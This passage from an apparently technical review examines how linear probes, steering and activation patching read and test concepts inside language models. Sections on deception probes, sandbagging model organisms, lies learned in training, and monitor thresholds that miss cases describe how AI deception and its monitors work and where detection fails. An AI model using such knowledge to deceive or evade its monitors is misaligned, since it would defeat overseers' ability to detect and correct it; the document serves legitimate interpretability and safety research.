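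The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. Models like these, deliberately given a flaw so that people can study it, are called model organisms. Probes on them had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. This is strong evidence that the original scores depended on text that a reader could have flagged, but weaker evidence that probes can't detect unspoken intentions, because a model trained to give wrong answers may do so without intending to.

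### Controls for correlates

Matched pairs hold everything constant except the target. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful stereotypes with safe counterparts. Some pairs differed only by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the consistency scores in models that had separated the pairs well, so an extra word alone was not enough to produce the original scores. But the scores would also have dropped if the probe had learned to detect "not". Ruling that out requires pairs in which the negated sentence is the harmful one, so that "not" no longer predicts the label.

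Researchers can also delete a suspected cue and test again. Any deletion disturbs the activations, so they should compare the result with the effect of deleting a random passage of the same length. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words from prompts reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper presents this as evidence that the probes depended on keywords, and it probably is. But as in the worked example, a score that low means the ranking is reversed. Flipping the probe's sign would raise the AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separated the two classes without those words. The paper's other test, in which malicious and benign prompts share a vocabulary, is easier to interpret and also exposed weaknesses in standard probes.

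The text-only classifiers described earlier can also test for correlates. If the strongest of them performs as well as the probe, the labels have not separated the concept from the wording. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this test to probes for benchmark contamination, which is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. These probes compare suspect questions with questions the model can't have seen, which are often newer and therefore differ in topic and style.

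Braun requires that someone who sees only the text be unable to tell the two sets apart. Only splitting a single pool of questions at random before training guarantees this. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate the contribution of surface differences and subtract it. Braun's estimate varied between random splits 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance distribution used for the significance test. Allowing for this extra variation raised the paper's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

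### Testing on whole new datasets

A correlate that holds in one dataset may not hold in another, so one way to test for correlates is to hold out whole datasets. This works only if the correlate is absent from the held-out datasets. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about geography, science or history transferred to the other two subjects with an AUROC of 1.0 each time. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

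*How well do truth probes generalise?* ran a much broader test, fitting about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat with eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and testing each probe on every dataset. Among probes from layer 13 upwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe fitted directly on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best recovered 92.8% on average.

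This measure makes weak probes look better than they are. On a two-way task where the best direct probe is 62.5% accurate, guessing recovers 80% of that accuracy. The author checked that the accuracies used for comparison seemed sensible but did not include them in the report.

A reply to that post gives better evidence that probes can detect more than whether a statement is commonly asserted. It describes results from a revision of *The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to it was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish translations. A probe that tracked likelihood would get most of these statements wrong, but truth probes often transferred to them well. The revision also compared 7B, 13B and 70B models and found better transfer in the larger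 ones. The failures Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation may therefore be partly due to their model, their choice of very late layers or their nonlinear probes.

### Deception probes in small and large models

Deception probes have produced the most conflicting results. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research fitted a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on different material, such as role-play and insider trading, and reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

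Probes did far worse in smaller models on three of Apollo's datasets. In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes fitted on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on a dataset other than the one used for fitting, the average was 0.468. Probes fitted on role-play ranked sandbagging responses nearly backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The role-play data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so these probes may have been detecting style or format.

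The two experiments also differ in ways other than model size. The small models processed responses that the 70B model had written, and each of their probes was trained on one kind of deception instead of on paired instructions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also reports that probes on Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B collapse when the data change.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, provide a more controlled comparison. They tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, fitting the detectors separately for each model. Two were linear or small nonlinear probes. One followed Apollo's method, and the other read the activation when the model answered the question "did you lie?". When system prompts induced the lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. *Scaling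 Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* likewise found stronger detectors in larger Llama-3 models, over a range from 1B to 405B parameters.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Apollo's released code set the threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught from at least 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect Apollo's AUROCs.

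Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. On 13 model organisms, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well.

To look for the cause, the researchers then prompted some of the original models to behave the same way. The Apollo-style probe failed there too, so it seems not to generalise to this style of lying. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted versions but had a median of 0.65 on the model organisms, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause for that probe.

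Part of the trouble may be that "deception" covers several concepts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of the performance of deception probes to the instructions used to fit them. Targeting probes at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved detection by 20% on average across ten scenarios. An earlier version of the paper, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), advises organisations to build specialised probes instead of looking for a universal one. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false, which even a perfect probe for false statements would miss.

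A probe can transfer poorly even when there is a shared signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* split activations into their main directions of variation and used a language model to identify those that seemed to express deception in general. Restricting the probe to those directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice of directions on one insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging. The directions that the original probes weighted most heavily appeared to carry surface features of the fitting data. The probe in the worked example had the same problem, because it gave most of its weight to common assertion.

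### The wrong target in Othello

A badly chosen target can also make a probe fail when the model does represent something very close to it. The best-known case comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They used probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were highly accurate, but linear probes did poorly.

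In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". Without this result, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains that these labels suit the model because it plays both black and white moves. The rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the current player, not on which are black.

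This change of labels matters so much to a linear probe because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. Let p be 1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black exactly when p × m = 1.

| Current player | p | Disc | m | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | mine | 1 | black |
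| Black | 1 | yours | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | mine | 1 | white |
| White | −1 | yours | −1 | black |

If the activations contain p and m as separate directions, a linear probe can read either one. But no weighted sum of p and m separates black from white, because the two black cases lie at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases lie at the other two. A nonlinear probe can multiply p by m to get the colour. A linear probe for colour would succeed if it were fitted only on Black's turns, and the same probe with its weights reversed would succeed on White's turns.

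Li's nonlinear probes therefore correctly showed that the model kept track of the board, but their labels did not match the variables it used. When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, encoded nonlinearly, or linear under a different description. Trying other descriptions is easy for Othello, where anyone can list the plausible ones, but much harder for truth or deception. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that the models learned highly similar board features.

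Truth probes may fail on negated statements for a similar reason. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product t × n is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without any negation, so it is 1 for both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that reads this product classifies every plain sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. This could explain accuracies below 50%, though Levinstein and Herrmann did not test it.

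### Whether truth probes read beliefs

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not be reading what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activations into accurate answers that play no part in what the model does.

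Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan and others had argued that a system that only predicts the next word can't be tracking truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because it helped. They think whether language models also track truth is largely an empirical question.

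Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about claims the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
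- **Use:** the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

Uniformity matters because truth probes are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The condition is strict. If the truth direction reverses between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of reading it. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction appears to differ between plain and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider weak evidence against uniformity. *How well do truth probes generalise?* takes its results as evidence for a single notion of truth in Llama-2-13b-chat, though it allows that the model might represent truth in several distinct but highly correlated ways.

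Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but people could not extract them systematically. Herrmann and Levinstein also expect better methods to reveal uniformity that simple probes miss, as a better choice of labels did in Othello. But uniformity alone doesn't show that a probe has found truth, since a model might also represent what people commonly assert in the same way for every subject.

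Cooney and colleagues apply a similar standard to the models used for testing lie detectors. A model that makes a false statement is lying only if it believes the statement is false. They found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of model organisms. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can already detect another way.

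For their own models, they first looked for the belief in the written reasoning, then tested whether it affected unrelated tasks. Some of these models had learned to believe that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a first-person sentence into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender, such a model should choose the endings that match its belief. On held-out tasks of this kind, the models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%.

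## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The fourth premise is that the model uses what the probe reads. Researchers often conflate three relevant claims about a direction in activation space. The first is that a probe can read the target along the direction. The second is sufficiency, which means that adding the direction makes the model behave as if the concept were present. The third is necessity, which means that removing the direction weakens or stops the behaviour. None of these claims implies the others. For example, if natural activations never vary along a direction, no probe can read anything from it, but adding it may still change the output.

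### Steering, erasure and interchange

Testing for either sufficiency or necessity requires an intervention. The researcher runs the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer, edits the activation h, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of an unedited run.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d, which has length 1:

h′ = h + αd

If the model refuses more requests as α grows, the direction is sufficient to cause refusals at that layer, on those prompts.

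Erasure subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along d:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Now d·h′ = 0 for every input, so a probe with weights d gives every input the same score. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on something that lay along d.

Interchange, also called activation patching, takes the new value from a second run on a different prompt. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, used it to study temporal horizon, the time scale that a prompt implies. In full patching, they replaced the whole activation from a short-horizon prompt with the one from a long-horizon prompt. In directional patching, they moved only the part along d:

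h′ = h_short + (d·h_long − d·h_short)d

If d = (1, 0), h_short = (1, 5) and h_long = (4, 2), the patched activation is (4, 5). Its first entry comes from the long-horizon prompt and its second from the short-horizon prompt.

Any large enough edit will change a model's output, so researchers repeat the experiment with edits of the same size in random directions. For steering, this means using the same α. For erasure, the random edit has to move the activation as far as the real one did. Just erasing a random direction changes almost nothing, because in 4,096 dimensions a typical activation has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction, but it may have much more along a concept direction.

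### Why a good readout can be a poor lever

Take two entries of an activation:

h₁ = c + n
h₂ = n

Here c is the concept and n is unrelated noise, such as the formality of the text. The second entry carries no information about the concept, and the first contains the concept mixed with noise. But h₁ − h₂ = c exactly, so the best probe has weights w = (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise in the first.

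Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers, whose sensors may all pick up the patient's heartbeat. A surgeon who took large weights as a map of where a brain function lies might cut the wrong tissue. They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which shows how the data change when the signal changes. Probe weights are a filter. The formula that converts filters to patterns is

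A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where the columns of W are the filters, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals. For a single probe, this becomes

a = Σw / var(w·h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is therefore the covariance between one activation entry and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score.

In the example, let C be the variance of the concept and N the variance of the noise. The rows of Σ are (C + N, N) and (N, N), so Σw = (C, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, which is C, gives a = (1, 0). The pattern correctly shows that only the first entry carries the concept.

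When the concept naturally rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights moves it by (1, −1), as if the concept had risen by 2 and the noise had fallen by 1. The effect on the output depends on how later layers combine the two entries. The table shows the effect of a step of length 1 in each direction.

| What later layers read | Step along the probe's weights | Step along the pattern |
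|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.71 | 1 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 1.41 | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 1 |

Changing activations along the probe's direction is the more effective intervention if later layers cancel the noise as the probe does, but it has no effect if they add the entries together. The probe is perfectly accurate in all three cases, so its accuracy can't show which one holds.

Erasing the probe's direction can also mislead, because it turns the activation into (c/2 + n, c/2 + n), which still contains the concept at half strength. If the behaviour survived, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the concept. Erasing the pattern instead leaves (0, n), which doesn't contain the concept. The pattern here is also the direction of the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*,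 found that the best direction for steering is closer to that difference than the best direction for probing is.

The best weights also depend on the noise. If h₂ = kn, the best probe is (1, −1/k).

| Second entry | Best probe weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| n | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 2n | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| −n | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The first and last probes have perpendicular weights, although both return exactly c. Refitted probes for two checkpoints can therefore have different weights even if the concept's direction has not moved. Haufe and colleagues often found that recordings of the same person in the same session gave considerably different filters, while the patterns stayed relatively stable.

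Cancellation is rarely perfect in real data, but the problem remains. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The labels have a correlation of 0.04 with the second channel, 0.83 with the first, and 0.92 with the weighted combination.

A pattern's quality depends on the probe it comes from, because noise left in the probe's score also appears in the pattern. The pattern also includes anything that varies with the score, so it can't separate truth from a correlate such as how often a claim is asserted. Because it only describes how activations vary, it isn't evidence that later layers use them.

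### Whether an edit does what it is meant to do

An intervention tests whether a model uses a concept only if it changes that concept and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this for BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They gave it sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb should agree with "boy". They edited the activation at the blank to change whether the subject was singular or plural, and tried to leave the grammatical number of "keys" unchanged.

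To check the edits, they trained separate validation probes on other sentences, chosen so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output is to the intended value. If an edit is meant to make the subject plural and the probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity here, unlike selectivity in control tasks, measures how little the probe's output for the other noun changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.6 scores 0.72. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low reliability because its completeness is low.

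They compared two methods that remove a property with four that replace its value, for example changing singular to plural. Every method involved a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Nonlinear edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers. The removal methods were far less reliable than the replacement methods, which is a problem for necessity tests because they depend on removal.

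As with any probe, an edit might change a validation probe's output without changing anything BERT uses. But the more reliable edits also had more effect on BERT's choice of verb, which is some evidence that the validation probes measured something relevant to that choice.

When an edit has no effect, the model may still use the concept. Steering may fail because the direction has little influence on the output being measured. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering had no effect on concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output. Erasure may fail because other components compensate for the missing one.

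Steering and erasure sometimes give different results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a model's errors on medical questions. Steering did not correct the errors, and the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). Yet erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The paper attributes this drop to overlap, since 88% of the signal that defined the direction was shared with computation the task needed. The model therefore depended on something along that direction, but the drop does not show that it depended on the named concept.

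### Heads that encode and heads that act

A model can also use a variable in different places from where probes read it best. Gupta and Shenk tested this in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts included pairs such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" and the same sentence ending "in five years". Other pairs had no words for time and named only activities, such as paying seasonal bills or planning an estate.

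Linear probes distinguished short from long horizons with 98.8% to 99.5% accuracy at each model's best layer, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. The results of directional patching varied more across models. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B, one direction accounted for much of the full patch's effect in early layers and progressively less in later layers. The other models showed no consistent trend. In Llama-3.1-8B, directional patching did almost nothing, although full patching had a normal effect. Gupta and Shenk could not tell whether this model uses a different direction or the experiment was faulty.

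They then looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. They ranked each model's heads by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from the head's output, and again by how much patching that head alone affected the model's output. When the prompts stated the time scale, the two top-ten lists had no heads in common in six models and one in the seventh. When the prompts only implied it, the largest overlap was three heads.

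The overlaps are close to chance, so they don't show that models keep the two roles apart. Two random lists of ten heads would share about half a head on average in Gemma2-2B, which has 208 heads, and less in the larger models. Knowing that a head is among the most decodable therefore barely helps predict whether it is among the most important. Across all heads, the correlations between measures of encoding and measures of use were weak but positive, from 0.04 to 0.31.

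Two features of the data would weaken any such correlation. Probes could read the horizon almost everywhere, with a median accuracy of 93% to 98% across heads, so the probe ranking often separates heads that differ very little. The measures of use were also noisy. Patching a head and disabling it gave rankings that correlated at 0.23 to 0.66 in six models and at −0.12 in Pythia-12B. Pythia was also an exception in that its encoding and causal heads overlapped substantially when Gupta and Shenk set a low threshold for causal importance.

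Much of the causal effect seems to come from outside the attention heads. In the Qwen and Llama models, 72% to 89% of the MLPs passed the threshold for causal importance, compared with 3% to 10% of the heads. A probe may therefore read the horizon accurately from the output of a head that contributes almost nothing to the model's answer, even though the model does use the horizon.

### Unnatural activations and hidden pathways

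Interventions can also make a model look as if it uses a variable that it normally ignores. Editing an activation may create one that no real input would produce, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never respond to natural activations.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such departures harmless in some cases and pernicious in others. Pernicious departures include those that activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. Suppose that natural scores along a refusal direction run from −2 to 2, and that one unit in a later MLP outputs zero until the score passes 5, then makes an apology more likely. Steering the score to 8 produces apologies through this unit, which plays no part in natural refusals. The direction is sufficient for the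 behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how the model normally refuses.

Full patching is less prone to this problem because the new activation comes from a real run. Directional patching combines parts of two activations, and the result may not resemble either one.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in models to measure the risk that an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers knew which interventions relied on the pathways. A check for units active outside their normal range identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, as long as the pathway showed up in individual units.

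The results were worst for distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions until swapping the activations along them between two runs produces the expected answer. This training favors any directions that change the output. On a task involving gender, when the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through those pathways.

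In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is good evidence that such artefacts are rare in these models, but the check could miss a pathway in which many units each contribute a little. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping edited scores within their natural range and checking that small steps also have some effect.

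### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about model internals using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, and the counterfactual question concerns a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

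| Rung | Question | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Interventional | Does editing the activation change refusals? | This edit changes refusals under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks. |
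| Counterfactual | What edit would have made the model refuse this jailbreak? | This edit would have caused a refusal in this run. | The edit would work on other inputs. |

A probe's accuracy is evidence on the lowest rung, and steering is evidence on the middle one. Joshi and colleagues say that steering identifies a "control handle". To call the direction an internal variable for refusal, researchers would also need evidence that it works on other kinds of data, affects little besides refusal and fits with the rest of the model's computation.

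They place necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. An average can hide changes on individual inputs. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts before erasure and 40 after. Erasure may have stopped 40 refusals, or it may have stopped 60 and caused 20 new ones. In the second case, the direction affected 80 prompts, twice as many as the average suggests.

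Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But researchers can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with and without the edit, holding all random choices fixed, which they can't do with patients in a medical trial. This shows what the edit does on that prompt, but not whether it changed only refusal or what should stay fixed afterwards. If later layers can rebuild the erased information, the measured effect depends on whether the researcher lets them.

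In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, such as the claim that a component "encodes" a concept. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The count also depends on which level of causal claim they assigned to each verb, and not every author who writes "encodes" means to make a causal claim.

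### Vectors that drive a task in only one format

Even strong evidence that a model uses a vector doesn't show that the vector is stable. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that drive its performance on a task are also the parts that represent the task the same way across prompt formats. They studied two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations between words, such as antonym and cause. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts.

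Their function vectors come from activation patching. A clean prompt gives examples of a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, and ends with the unanswered query "clean →". A corrupted prompt pairs the same answers with unrelated words, such as house → cold. The researchers took each attention head's average output on clean prompts, inserted it into runs on corrupted prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs.

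They chose the heads for their concept vectors without any intervention. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether prompts with the same relation produced more similar outputs regardless of format. They added up the outputs of the heads that did best on this test.

The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the models, and their top 20 shared at most four. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but within one type of format, the average cosine similarity between function vectors was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

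The researchers then steered the models on prompts that mixed two tasks. In one, the prompt for Llama 3.1 70B contained both antonyms and French translations before the word "salty". Without steering, the model assigned a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability after the researchers added an antonym vector.

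| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in French "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector worked best when the formats matched. Otherwise, it also carried over the language or layout of the prompts it came from. The concept vector favoured the same answer each time. These results are from a single query, at the layer where each vector worked best, but Opiełka and colleagues also found across models that function vectors had larger effects in the matching format, while concept vectors were more consistent across formats.

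Near-orthogonal vectors can still share a concept. Suppose each function vector is one unit of relation plus three units of format, with all these components at right angles. Two vectors for the same relation in different formats then have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and two vectors for different relations in the same format have 0.9. These values resemble the measured ones, so the relation component may be the same in every format but much smaller than the format component. Opiełka and colleagues also conclude that function vectors mix the two. A probe or steering vector built from one format would contain the same mixture, so it could fail on another format even in the same model and checkpoint.

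Concept vectors are stable across formats, but they had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Activation patching also failed to identify the concept-vector heads, even when the researchers patched between formats. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may recognise the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it, or that they may form a backup circuit that does little in normal use. If they are a backup circuit, a probe on them would read a stable variable that the model hardly uses.

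## What makes a variable in two models the same

The fifth premise is that a variable's counterpart in a second model is the same variable. Comparing the two models' activations entry by entry can't show whether this is true, because networks can hold the same information in different coordinates and behave identically.

### Rotating the activations

The earlier probe, with weights (2, −1), bias −1 and threshold 0, correctly classified four sentences about Paris and seven. Suppose a second model computes the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and its next layer first rotates them back. The two models then produce the same output for every input.

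| Sentence | Label | First model | Second model | Old probe on second model | Rotated probe on second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −5 | 2 |
| Seven is a prime number. | true | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | −8 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | −8 | −2 |
| Seven is an even number. | false | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −3 | −2 |

The old probe classifies every sentence in the second model as false. Turning its weights by the same 90 degrees gives (1, 2), which restores all the original scores. No information has changed, but the old and new weights are perpendicular, so comparing them directly would make the probes look unrelated.

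*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* makes a more general version of this argument. Two models can give identical outputs and differ arbitrarily inside, but both compute word scores from their final activations by taking weighted sums and adding constants. The paper concludes that a family of probes should be stable under changes of coordinates that take this same form. Linear probes with a bias meet this condition if they are refitted and the change is reversible, but single-neuron probes do not.

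### Four criteria of sameness

The internal representations of separately trained models usually differ by more than a rotation, so researchers need a criterion for matching variables between models. They use four, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The least demanding criterion for calling a variable the same in two models is that a probe succeeds in both when refitted to each. This criterion can be met however the models' representations are rotated relative to each other. But one probe may track whether a sentence is true while the other tracks whether it is familiar. Comparing the probes' scores sentence by sentence can reveal this difference. For example, if both probes are 90% accurate but make their errors on different sentences, they agree on only 80% of sentences.

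A stricter criterion is that an alignment map carries the first model's direction to the second's. Researchers fit this map from one model's activations to the other's, using the same inputs for both. If the map is a matrix M, the pattern a (the way activations move when the concept changes) becomes Ma, but the probe's weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw. These transformations are the same if M is a rotation but differ if M stretches some directions more than others, so patterns may match under the map while weights do not, or the reverse.

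The result also depends on which maps are allowed. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, but a general invertible matrix can map any direction to any other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any network counts as an implementation of any algorithm for its task if the map is unrestricted. A match is therefore informative only if the map is restricted, fitted without concept labels, and tested on new inputs.

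The next criterion counts a variable as the same in two models if a frozen decision rule from the first also works on the second. Researchers apply the first model's probe weights, bias and threshold to the second model, through an alignment map if necessary, without using any concept labels from the second model. Developers would like to reuse a monitor this way after a model update. Success shows that the probe's scores have similar levels in both models, as well as similar rankings. It doesn't show whether the probe reads the concept itself or a correlate, or whether either model uses the variable.

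The most demanding criterion is that the variable plays the same causal role in both models. Matching interventions should have matching effects, so if erasing the variable stops refusals in one model, it should stop them in the other. A variable can meet this criterion and still fail the frozen-rule test. In the rotated model, the variable does the same job, but the old probe fails without a map. The criterion doesn't specify how precisely to describe a causal role, which is the hardest part of the problem.

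### Comparing score levels

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test score means the same thing in two groups of people. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopted a definition that he credited to Gideon Mellenbergh. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as:

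F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the observed score, ξ is the person's true level of the trait, g is the person's group, and F is the probability distribution of the score. Sühr and colleagues use the definition to argue that a personality test designed for people may not measure the same trait, or any trait, in a language model.

For a probe, X is the score it gives an input, ξ is the level of the concept in that input, and g is the model that processed it. If the concept is harmfulness, for example, the equation means that once we know how harmful a request is, knowing which model processed it gives no further information about the score. If ξ is a true-or-false label, researchers can test this by comparing the two models' score distributions for true sentences, and then for false ones. They can also run the same sentence through both models, whereas psychologists comparing two countries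 can't test the same pupil as a member of each group.

The weaker forms of invariance come from a linear model of the score:

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading λ is how much the score rises when the concept rises by 1, the intercept α is the average score when the concept is 0, and ε is noise. *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) describes four levels of invariance. The last column applies them to probes.

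| Form of invariance | What must match | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which scores depend on which concepts | whether the same kind of variable is present |
| Weak, or metric | also the loadings | differences between scores |
| Strong, or scalar | also the intercepts | average score levels |
| Strict | also the amount of noise | error rates at a fixed threshold |

Suppose harmfulness, ξ, runs from 0 to 4, and a probe's score without noise is 2ξ − 4 in one model and ξ − 3 in another. Both scores rank requests correctly, as any score with a positive loading on ξ would, so their AUROCs are equal. But a threshold of 0 flags requests above level 2 in the first model and only those above level 3 in the second. The second monitor would therefore miss a request at level 2.5 that the first would flag. A shared threshold flags the same requests in both models only if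 both scores cross it at the same level of harmfulness.

Noise also affects how often a threshold wrongly flags harmless requests. If these requests have an average score of −2 in both models and the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 0 wrongly flags 2.3% of them when the standard deviation is 1, and 15.9% when it is 2. Meredith made a similar point about selecting employees or students, which is that equally qualified applicants have different chances of being chosen if scores are noisier in one group.

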